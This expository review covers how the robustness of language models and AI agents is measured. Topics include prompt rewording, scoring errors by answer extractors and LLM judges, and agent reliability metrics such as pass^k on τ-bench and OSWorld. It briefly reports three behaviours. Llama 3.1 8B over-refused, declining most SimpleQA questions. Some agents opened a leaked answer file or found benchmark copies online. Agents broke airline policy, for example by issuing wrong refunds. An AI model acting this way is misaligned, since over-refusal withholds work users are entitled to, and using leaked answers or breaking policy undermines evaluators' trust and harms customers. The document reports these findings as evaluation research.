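On GSM8K, instability falls steadily as accuracy rises, much as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would predict. On SimpleQA, Qwen 3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B are about equally accurate, but rewording changed Qwen's results on eleven times as many questions as Llama's. Llama was very consistent because it declined to answer about 95% of the questions, which also made it of little use.

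High accuracy on an easy task does not guarantee robustness either. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's SST-2 tests, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 3 4B scored almost the same (92.1% and 92.3%) under the usual prompt, which put the instruction next to the question. Under the prompt that had lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy, which put the instruction before the sentence, Phi-4-mini fell to 86.0% and Gemma to 48.8%.

The results in *Brittlebench* support the researchers' claim that accuracy does not fully determine robustness, but they also show that the two are related. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 8B had almost the same original accuracy, but they lost an average of 2.6 and 6.6 points, respectively, over the four groups of perturbations. Across all eight models, however, the more accurate ones tended to lose less, with a rank correlation of 0.67.

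### An experiment that could settle the question

Neither of the two conflicting studies was designed to compare models at equal accuracy while separating the effects of wording from chance variation. An experiment could do both as follows.

1. The evaluator chooses several benchmarks, some easy and some hard, and a group of models with nearly equal accuracy on each.
2. Every model answers each question in ten checked wordings, with ten runs of each wording.
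3. For each question, the evaluator calculates the model's average mark under each wording, then the variance of these ten averages. Part of this variance is chance, because ten runs give only an approximate average. The effect of wording is what remains:

   variance due to wording = variance of the ten averages − (variance between runs / 10)

4. The evaluator compares this figure between models, using questions that are equally hard for each of them.
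5. The evaluator checks whether the models that are least affected by wording on one benchmark are also the least affected on the others.

With 500 questions per benchmark, this takes 50,000 answers per model on each benchmark. If models of equal accuracy are equally affected by wording, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues are right and a separate robustness test adds little. If some models are less affected than others of equal accuracy on every benchmark, robustness is a property of the model, and buyers could rely on a general robustness score. If models of equal accuracy differ, but in a different order on each benchmark, robustness is distinct from accuracy, but an evaluator would have to measure it on the task they care about.

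The existing evidence on the last step is only suggestive. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that a model's size did not predict its spread, with correlations between −0.24 and 0.47 on their five benchmarks. In their published spreads for ten models, the rank correlation between SST-2 and the science benchmark ARC-Challenge is 0.84, so models that were sensitive to the prompt on one tended to be sensitive on the other.

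The correlation between SST-2 and MMLU-Pro is only 0.22. The five models studied most closely answered no more than about 30% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so they had few correct answers that could become incorrect. The high correlation with ARC-Challenge might reflect a lasting difference between the models, or it might arise because some models put their answers where the scoring software did not check, regardless of the benchmark.

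## Does the instability lie in the model or in the scoring?

Rewording a prompt can lower a model's score even if all its answers stay correct, because the scoring software may not recognise an answer in an unexpected form. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that such errors account for much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies reported.

### Four ways to score an answer

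Evaluators often score multiple-choice tests by comparing option probabilities, without having the model write a response. The software looks up the probability that the model assigns to each option, such as "A" or "B", as the next piece of text, and treats the most probable option as the model's answer. With pattern extraction, the model writes a response and the software searches it for fixed text, such as "The answer is" followed by a letter. Mathematical checkers extract the final expression and test whether it equals the reference answer. An LLM judge assesses whether the response matches the reference answer.

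Suppose the pen question has the options A (£6), B (£8), C (£12) and D (£24). The table shows how two simple patterns and a reliable judge would mark three correct responses.

| Response | "The answer is" plus a letter | First capital letter from A to D | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is B." | Right | Right | Right |
| "A dozen pens cost £8, so I choose B." | Wrong | Wrong (reads "A") | Right |
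| "Four sets at £2 each make £8." | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

A prompt that asks for "The answer is" followed by a letter will produce mostly responses like the top one. A prompt that ends with "Choose your answer:" may produce all three kinds, which will make the model appear worse at arithmetic.

Option probabilities can also mislead when a model would not answer with a letter. A model about to write "Four sets" gives little probability to any of the four letters, and the small differences between them may not match the answer it would have written. Sclar and colleagues used such probabilities in the FormatSpread test where deleting two colons greatly changed the score.

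### Errors in mathematical checkers and judges

Mathematical checkers often reject correct answers over trivial differences in notation. To measure this without human marking, Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a full stop. Xin then gave four widely used checkers the kinds of rewrite each should handle, and their acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures in the default set-up of one popular library. Another checker accepted 10,001 in place of 10,000, because its permitted error grows with the size of the number. Real models do not produce these rewrites equally often, so the figures do not show how many of their answers a checker would mark wrongly.

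Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based checkers on real model outputs. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected an average of 14% of correct answers. They rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder questions with more complicated answers.

LLM judges accept wrong answers more often than rule-based checkers do. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a comparison on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, while an LLM judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

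The effect of such errors on a robustness test depends on whether they change with the wording. If a scorer rejects a share r of correct answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones, then

measured accuracy = f + (1 − f − r) × true accuracy

When r and f are the same under every wording, the scorer cannot create differences between wordings, but it multiplies real ones by 1 − f − r, which shrinks them. For the language model above, that factor is 0.50, so a real loss of ten points would look like a loss of five. A small spread under an LLM judge could therefore mean that the judge is inaccurate.

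A scorer creates false differences when its error rates vary with the wording. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly under each of two wordings, but the scorer rejects 2% of the correct answers under one and 12% under the other. The measured scores are 78.4% and 70.4%, an eight-point difference caused entirely by the scorer.

### What changed when Hua and colleagues used a judge

Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the requested answer format. They scored the models by conventional methods and with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, which received the question, the reference answer and the model's response.

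On the science benchmark ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when the researchers compared option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers instead, accuracy averaged 90% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The rankings of the four open models were also more stable under the judge. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the rankings under different templates.

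| Benchmark | Option probabilities | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

An older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, showed the same pattern. Its standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8, and its average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%.

The judge was too accurate for its errors to have hidden large differences. Three students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with every question asked under all 12 templates. Cohen's kappa between the students' majority verdict and the judge was 0.92 overall and 0.98 on ARC-Challenge, though only 0.67 on NarrativeQA. Using GPT-4o mini as the judge gave almost the same results on ARC-Challenge.

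On MATH, careful rules did as well as the judge. The software extracted the answer the model had marked as final, simplified it and checked whether it was equivalent to the reference answer. The average rank correlation was 0.96 with either method, and accuracy varied little between templates. This stability is compatible with the errors that Huang and colleagues found, because a checker that rejects the same share of correct answers under every template lowers the score without making it vary more between templates. The MATH prompts also contained worked examples, which probably taught the models to mark their answers in the expected way.

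The multiple-choice comparison changed how the models answered as well as how they were scored. Models wrote a response for the LLM judge but wrote nothing when the researchers compared option probabilities. The improvement may therefore come from letting the models write, and good rules for extracting answers from the text might have achieved as much. The experiment is strong evidence against using option probabilities to measure the robustness of models that will write their answers in practice, but weaker evidence that LLM judges are better than rules.

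### How far the conclusion reaches

Hua and colleagues varied only the templates, so their results do not explain the losses from typing errors in *Brittlebench* or from paraphrased questions in the work of Faghih and colleagues.

Even in Hua and colleagues' own data, some of the instability remains after people mark the answers. The students found that Gemma-2 was either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12 on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, 68% of the MATH questions and only 52% of the GPQA questions. Hua and colleagues cite these results as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That describes average accuracy fairly, because gains and losses cancel, but it is a poor description for someone who asks a single hard question. The researchers ran each template only once, so chance may explain some of the changes, although they always took the most probable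 token.

The GPQA rankings also stayed unstable under the judge, with a correlation of 0.50. Chance could account for much of this instability, since the test used four small models and 198 questions.

### Should format failures count?

A person who reads "eight pounds" has the right answer, but an invoicing program that expects a number may stop working. If software will read the output and the prompt states the required format, breaking that format is a real failure. A developer would fix it differently from an arithmetic error, so a report should list format errors and arithmetic errors separately.

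*Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) reports format errors separately from wrong answers. All 792 outputs in its main test followed the required format, and the scoring software could read 789 of them as mathematics. Showing the answer options raised the number of correct answers from 67 to 118 out of 198. Format errors cannot explain that rise, because almost every output was readable, but lucky guesses could explain part of it.

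Evaluators can reduce extraction errors by demanding a strict format, but *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off, since free text gives the model room to reason. NVIDIA's single-letter prompt probably restricted reasoning in this way, and more lenient scoring would not have restored it.

### Are the judges themselves robust?

An evaluator who replaces rules with a judge adds another prompt, whose wording can affect the results. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge saw every item under two instructions that differed only in wording. For example, one asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and another whether it was "accurate". The researchers also repeated the instructions unchanged, then calculated

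cost of rewording = agreement between repeats − agreement between wordings

Claude Haiku, for example, gave a summary the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the instruction was identical and 79.2% of the time when it was reworded, a drop of 20.6 points. The table shows averages over judges and leaves out results where a judge agreed with its own repeats less than 90% of the time, since lower initial agreement limits how far it can drop.

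| Task | Average cost of rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Pick the response that people preferred | 4.5 points |
| Pick the more relevant passage | 3.4 points |

Much of the coherence loss comes from the five-point scale, which lets a verdict shift by one point. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into "high" and "low", the loss shrank to 7.4 points. Related models from one developer may share weaknesses. After allowing for this, they could show losses above two points, their threshold for a meaningful effect, only for coherence and truth.

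Scoring errors can make judges look unstable too. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark in which one instruction had judges say whether a response contained errors. "Yes" then meant the opposite of "yes" under the other instructions, so a judge that was right both times appeared to contradict itself. The new version counts an unreadable verdict as a disagreement, which matters for a few judges on the passage task. Fewer than 1% of any judge's coherence verdicts were unreadable, so this cannot explain the largest loss. Nobody independently checked whether the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs call for the same judgment, which remains a weakness.

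None of the four *JudgeSense* tasks gives the judge a reference answer, so the results are a warning about judges that must evaluate without one, especially on a rating scale. They do not overturn the findings of Hua and colleagues, whose judge had a reference answer and only had to check for a match.

The order of the answers can matter even more than the instruction. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When a judge had to choose a winner, swapping the order reversed the choice in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Chance probably explains only a small part of this. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which tested two other judges, verdicts flipped about 3% to 8% of the time when the same prompt was repeated.

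Asking a judge to compare two answers in both orders helps to identify verdicts that deserve little trust. The four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) agreed with the reference verdict on 60% to 69% of the pairs where their choice stayed the same after the swap. On the other pairs they agreed on 47% to 51%, which is about chance level. Order matters less when the judge has a reference answer. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) found no reversals on two of three datasets and few on the third.

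### Separating scoring errors from model errors

An evaluator can separate the two kinds of error by marking the same outputs in several ways.

1. Before the test, the evaluator decides whether format is part of the task. If it is, every wording of the prompt states the required format.
2. The evaluator saves every output in full and records whether it hit the length limit, since a cut-off answer may look like a wrong one.
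3. The evaluator tries the scorer on answers whose correct mark is known, including equivalent forms of the reference, near misses and empty responses. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) ran 114 such cases for MATH and found one error, an empty answer that the judge accepted.
4. Rules mark all the outputs, and a judge with the reference answer reviews those the rules reject. Huang and colleagues found that this recovered about three more correct answers in every hundred, while over 98% of accepted answers were still correct.
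5. The evaluator checks the software that reads the judge's verdicts. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), the software read every "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT" because it searched for the shorter word first.
6. People mark a random sample of outputs from each wording, without knowing which wording produced them. The evaluator uses their marks to estimate r and f separately for each wording.
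7. The evaluator rewords the judge's instruction and has it mark the same outputs again, several times under each instruction. Any change beyond the variation between repeats comes from the judge's prompt. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) likewise tests the model's prompt and the judge's prompt separately.

In the invented example below, a model answers the same 1,000 questions under two wordings. The scoring rules never accept a wrong answer, and people have also graded every output.

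| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the rules accepted | 780 | 690 | −90 |
| Correct answers the rules rejected | 20 | 80 | +60 |
| All correct answers | 800 | 770 | −30 |

The published score would fall by nine points, six because of the scoring and three because of the model's answers. Running each wording several times would show whether the three-point loss is larger than chance would produce.

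## How is robustness evaluated in AI agents?

For an agent, each answer to a prompt is one step in a longer task. To move a customer to an earlier flight, an agent has to find the booking, check the airline's rules, search for seats, ask the customer to confirm and then change the database. The agent works through a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, keeps track of what has happened and carries out the model's actions.

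Mistakes accumulate over the steps of a task. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and never repairs an error completes a ten-step task 82% of the time and a 30-step task 55% of the time. Real agents sometimes notice and correct a mistake, but one misread instruction can also make every later step wrong.

An agent's environment can change while the prompt stays the same. A web page may have new content, a server may time out, or a database may return dates in another format. Most tasks also have several valid solutions, so a test that compared the agent's actions with a single reference solution would reject the others. The customer-service benchmark τ-bench instead compares the final state of its database with the correct one, so the agent can take any steps that lead to the right change in a booking.

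### Succeeding every time

τ-bench also introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent solves a task 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass^5 is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 33%. The similar-looking pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts, which here is 1 − 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or 99.97%. Pass@k is useful when someone can pick out the successful attempt, as a programmer can by running tests. An agent that issues refunds without supervision needs a high pass^k.

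To estimate pass^k for one task, the evaluator runs it n times, counts the c successes, and calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c successes) / (ways to choose k of the n runs)

If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five runs contain no failure, so the pass^5 estimate is 22%. Raising the measured 80% success rate to the fifth power would give 33%, but this overestimates pass^k on average.

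Pass^k measures how often an agent solves a task in all k runs. It is worst-case accuracy with repeated runs in place of different wordings, so it also falls as k grows if the agent's results vary between runs. The evaluator must calculate it for each task before averaging. An agent that always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks has a pass^5 of 80%, but raising its average success rate to the fifth power would give 33%.

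The gap between solving a task once and solving it every time can be large. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents on OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop software. GPT-5, using the Agent S3 scaffold, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times.

### Twelve measures of reliability

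A low pass^k can mean that an agent is erratic or that it cannot do the tasks at all. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They took four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve measures, each from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Dimension | Measure | Formula |
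|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between two runs' action frequencies |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average of (edits that turn one run's sequence into another's ÷ length of the longer one) |
| Consistency | Resources | e<sup>−v</sup>, where v is the average of (standard deviation ÷ mean) for cost, time and so on |
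| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with tool failures ÷ ordinary accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats ÷ ordinary accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy on paraphrases ÷ ordinary accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident of the success |
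| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity in the tasks where it broke one |

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

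The safety score has a similar weakness. It multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity, then subtracts the result from 1. In Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a results page from the same researchers, the model broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks with an average severity of 0.6, so it scored 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96. An agent that did the worst possible damage in 4% of tasks would get the same score, so readers need to see both the violation rate and the average severity.

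Rabanser and colleagues ran a six-part test on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, files and calculations, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

1. The agent attempts every task five times with the same instruction.
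2. It attempts five paraphrases of the instruction. GPT-4o writes these in the style of hurried users, with typing errors, fragments and endings such as "latest census pls".
3. It repeats the tasks while software makes tool calls fail, mostly with time-outs, server errors and messages that the agent has sent too many requests.
4. It repeats them with changed formats. For example, "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber" and 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM.
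5. After finishing a task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100.
6. GPT-4o reads the record of each run and looks for violations, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

### What the tests found

The researchers publish scores for every agent on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The table summarises its averages over the two benchmarks.

| Measure | Lowest of 15 | Median | Highest |
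|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 52.8% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Fault robustness | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Environment robustness | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| **Overall reliability** | **0.69** | **0.80** | **0.87** |

Eight of the 15 agents had a perfect score for fault robustness, but none did for prompt robustness. The agent most sensitive to paraphrases lost almost a quarter of its accuracy. Paraphrases reduced accuracy more on GAIA, where a misread question can lead to an entirely different web search, than on τ-bench, where few actions are valid. GPT-5.5 lost no accuracy to paraphrases on τ-bench, but its average over both benchmarks implies a prompt robustness score of about 0.90 on GAIA.

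Consistency also varied by benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 for consistency on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, according to its *Agent* page from Princeton University. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Consistent failure also counts as consistency, so an inaccurate agent can score well. The least accurate agent on the tracker, at 16.7%, had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80.

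All 15 agents were more consistent across runs in the mix of actions they took than in the order, which Rabanser and colleagues take as a sign of unstable planning. Some of the gap comes from the measures themselves, because runs with the same sequence of actions must also have the same mix, while runs with the same mix can differ in order. For example, one run might search, read and then book, while another reads, searches and then books.

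Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The gains on τ-bench were larger, as a comparison with Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows.

| τ-bench | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
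| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Fault robustness | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Environment robustness | 0.894 | 0.919 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Brier score | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on τ-bench rose by 19 points and reliability by 0.08. These gains are not directly comparable because reliability scores span a much narrower range, with even the worst agent on the tracker scoring 0.69. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 48% closer to a perfect score than GPT-5.2's, and its reliability was about 40% closer. By this measure, reliability did not lag far behind accuracy, at least for these two models.

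### How the design affects the scores

The Brier score depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as "independent of raw accuracy". An agent that states 95% confidence in every task would score 0.64 at GPT-5.2's accuracy and 0.81 at GPT-5.5's, without getting any better at predicting which tasks it will get right. That increase is larger than the actual increase from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is also better than GPT-5.2 at telling its successes from its failures, as its discrimination score shows.

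Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy has a correlation of about 0.93 with the Brier score, 0.92 with the overall score, 0.54 with the consistency score and 0.31 with the robustness score. The overall score therefore adds little information beyond accuracy, while the separate consistency and robustness scores add much more. One agent with 50% accuracy had the highest robustness score, 0.99, and the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55.

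The formula for outcome consistency should give 1 for a task that always ends the same way and 0 for a task that succeeds half the time. But five runs can't split evenly, so a task with a 50% success rate always scores above 0. Of the 32 equally likely sequences of results, 20 split 3–2 and score 0.04, ten split 4–1 and score 0.36, and two have five identical results and score 1, for an average of 0.2. A task that succeeds 80% of the time should score 0.36 but averages 0.49 over five runs.

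With K runs per task, an evaluator can correct the average score as follows:

corrected score = (K × score − 1) / (K − 1)

For five runs, this correction changes 0.2 to 0 and 0.49 to 0.36. It lowers GPT-5.5's score on τ-bench from 0.83 to 0.79 and the lowest score on the tracker from 0.55 to 0.44. The ranking by outcome consistency stays the same because every agent had five runs, but scores from tests with different numbers of runs are not comparable without the correction.

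An earlier version of the formula had a worse fault. It gave 0 to every task whose five results were not identical, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five was rated no more consistent than a coin flip. Four readers reported the mistake and the researchers replaced the formula, but an older copy of Princeton University's *Methodology* page still shows the old one.

Capping the robustness ratios at 1 hides improvements and makes some chance variation look like fragility. Suppose paraphrasing has no effect on an agent that solves 80% of tasks, but by chance it scores either 76% or 84% on the paraphrases. The ratios are 0.95 and 1.05, which average 1, but capping the second at 1 lowers the average to 0.975. Like the performance drop rate, these ratios mean little unless the original accuracy is reported with them.

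The near-perfect fault scores are weak evidence that agents handle failures well. Software selects 20% of tool calls to fail, but in the published pseudocode it then retries each of these calls up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. An error reaches the agent only if all three retries fail, which happens in 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An agent that makes ten calls per task would see no errors in about 81% of its tasks.

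On GAIA, the environment test also edits the question by changing its capitalization and adding words such as "please". A low score there could therefore reflect sensitivity to the prompt rather than to changes in the environment.

Faults in the scaffold can raise consistency. Before the final version of the study, the GAIA scaffold failed on every task with an Excel file because a software component was missing, and five failures out of five count as perfect consistency. Agents could also open a file containing the correct answers, and some found copies of the benchmark online. The researchers fixed these problems and retested. Because such problems can occur, an evaluator should read the records of an agent's runs before trusting a stable score.

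Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, and warn that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be in use. They couldn't set it for reasoning models, which ran at their defaults, so some of the differences in consistency between models may come from different temperature settings.

Removing randomness from the model does not always help. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues combined temperature zero with software that removes the effect of batch size. Pass^3 rose from 13% to 18% for the agent OpenCUA and from 15% to 21% for UI-TARS, but fell from 22% to 17% for an agent built on a small Qwen model. All three agents still solved fewer tasks three times in a row than in a single attempt, so small differences on the screen may have changed the outcome.

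### Repetition, rewording and faults together

Rabanser and colleagues change one thing at a time, but a real customer may send a garbled request while the server is slow. Gupta (2025) proposes testing such combinations in *ReliabilityBench*. The result is a "reliability surface", R(k, ε, λ), which gives the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts when the instruction is reworded with strength ε and tools fail with intensity λ.

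Gupta wrote 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and judged success by the system's final state. The weaker rewording used synonyms, new date formats and a different order of requirements. The stronger rewording added irrelevant remarks, paraphrases and corrections in the middle of the request. Each agent attempted every combination twice. In the fault condition, about 17.5% of tool calls failed, and the agent saw the error and had to decide what to do.

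Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% on the original instructions to 88.1% with rewording at the higher strength, and to 84.0% when faults were added. It is unclear whether rewording and faults worsen each other's effects, because the results for faults alone disagree. In one analysis, the success rate was 96.3% with a mixture of faults, while in another, faults lowered it by 7.5 to 10 percentage points.

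The paper also calls the 96.9% a single-run rate in one place and a pass^2 in another. It must be a single-run rate, because each strength had 160 runs, or 80 pairs, and 155 successes out of 160 is 96.9%, while no whole number of pairs out of 80 gives that figure. The headline loss therefore comes from rewording alone and does not measure repetition.

Most of the comparisons between agents depend on differences of only a few runs. ReAct, a simple scaffold that alternates reasoning and action, succeeded in 72 of 80 runs at the higher strength. Reflexion, which also has the model review its own failures, succeeded in 69. Gupta concludes that simpler scaffolds hold up better under stress, but a difference of three runs is too small to show that. The finding that rate limits do the most damage has the same problem, since agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs with rate limits and 77 of 80 with mixed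 faults. The surface is well designed but needs far more tasks.

### Ambiguous instructions

An agent may get different results on repeated runs because the task is ambiguous. Suppose a user asks for a larger title and the benchmark accepts only 24-point text. An agent that chooses 24 points on one run and 28 on the next has followed the instruction both times, but the benchmark marks the second run as a failure.

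Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured how much this matters by rewriting the OSWorld instructions to state what the grading software checks. The table gives the results for one attempt and for three successes in a row.

| Agent | Original, one attempt | Original, pass^3 | Clarified, one attempt | Clarified, pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 68.1% | 57.6% |
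| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 73.1% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 55.5% | 38.2% |

Clear instructions helped all three agents. The gain in pass^3 was statistically significant for GPT-5 and Claude when the researchers compared how many tasks became reliable with how many stopped being reliable. Some of the apparent unreliability therefore came from unclear instructions. The clarified instructions may also have made the tasks easier, because the researchers could see the checking code while writing them, although they tried to leave out details that would give away the solution. Even with clear instructions, the share of tasks GPT-5 solved three times in a row was about ten percentage points lower than the share it solved on an average attempt.

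Clarifying during the task helped more. After a failed attempt, a simulated user told the agent what it had got wrong and let it try again, up to five times. Pass^3 reached 63% for GPT-5, 71% for Claude and 63% for Kimi, compared with 56%, 67% and 50% when the agent learned only that it had failed. The simulated user knew the checking rules, so these results are upper estimates for real conversations.

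The same study shows how an average can hide a loss of reliability. The researchers compared three ordinary runs with one ordinary run plus two in which the screen looked slightly different but worked the same. Claude's average success fell from 70.2% to 67.5%, a ratio of 0.96, which would be near the top of Rabanser and colleagues' scale. Its pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a net loss of 20 tasks solved in all three runs. The change was smaller and not significant for GPT-5, and Kimi's results barely changed.

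### Does a ranking of agents rank the models?

All the results so far describe a model working through a particular scaffold, and the choice of scaffold can affect them a great deal. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, described on Princeton University's *HAL* page, originally tested Claude Opus 4.5 with a scaffold called CORE-Agent on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing scientific results. With a scaffold based on Claude Code and corrections to the grading, the model did so much better that the researchers declared the benchmark solved.

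Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked which conclusions still hold under such changes. They use "reliability" differently from Rabanser and colleagues, to mean how well a ranking would hold up with other tasks or scaffolds.

The method, generalizability theory, comes from psychological and educational testing. A pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the topic and the examiner. Someone comparing pupils treats differences between them as signal. If some examiners favour certain pupils, this adds noise, which averages out with more examiners. An examiner who is equally harsh to everyone does not affect the ranking. In agent evaluation, models correspond to pupils, tasks to topics and scaffolds to examiners.

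For a ranking of models based on n tasks and a scaffolds, the formula is

reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/a + E/(n × a))

M is the variance between the models' underlying abilities. T is large when different models do well on different tasks, and S is large when different models do well with different scaffolds. E is the remaining variation, which includes chance. Adding tasks shrinks T/n and the last term but does not change S/a.

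In the invented example below, M is 1, T is 2, S is 1 and E is 3.3.

| Design | Attempts per model | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, two scaffolds | 100 | 0.64 |
| 100 tasks, two scaffolds | 200 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited tasks, two scaffolds | – | 0.67 |
| 25 tasks, four scaffolds | 100 | 0.73 |
| 50 tasks, four scaffolds | 200 | 0.77 |

Doubling the number of tasks barely improves reliability. Halving the number of tasks and doubling the number of scaffolds raises it from 0.64 to 0.73, with the same number of attempts as the first design.

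Hardy and colleagues applied the method to 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from a collection called the Harbor Index. On the nine Leaderboard benchmarks, which supplied almost all the runs, the reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark that already has 300 tasks, it would raise the reliability from 0.148 to 0.153.

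The two ranges are compatible. If model A beats model B by a wide margin with one scaffold and loses by a wide margin with the other, a benchmark can rank the four model-scaffold combinations very reliably without clearly showing which model is better. A company buying a finished product needs only the ranking of combinations, but a developer who plans to put a model into a new scaffold needs to know how the models themselves rank.

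The researchers also estimated how closely model rankings under two different scaffolds would agree on the same tasks. The estimated agreement was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web. The high agreement on CORE-Bench is consistent with the jump in Claude Opus 4.5's score, because a better scaffold can raise scores without changing the order of most models.

These estimates are uncertain because each of the nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.58, so agreement could be anywhere from almost none to moderate. Few combinations of model, scaffold and task were run more than once, so the method cannot separate run-to-run variation from the rest of E. As with Kendall's tau, adding very weak models to the comparison would make the ranking look more reliable.

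To rank models on agent tasks in general, it helps more to spread the tasks over several benchmarks than to enlarge one. Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 from one benchmark and 0.75 from nine with the same number of tasks. Running the whole set cost more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a reliability of roughly 0.71.

Hardy and colleagues checked the pooled estimates against four benchmarks they had not used. The average Kendall's tau was 0.79 for their estimates of model ability and 0.46 for a simple average of benchmark scores. This is encouraging, but three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models.

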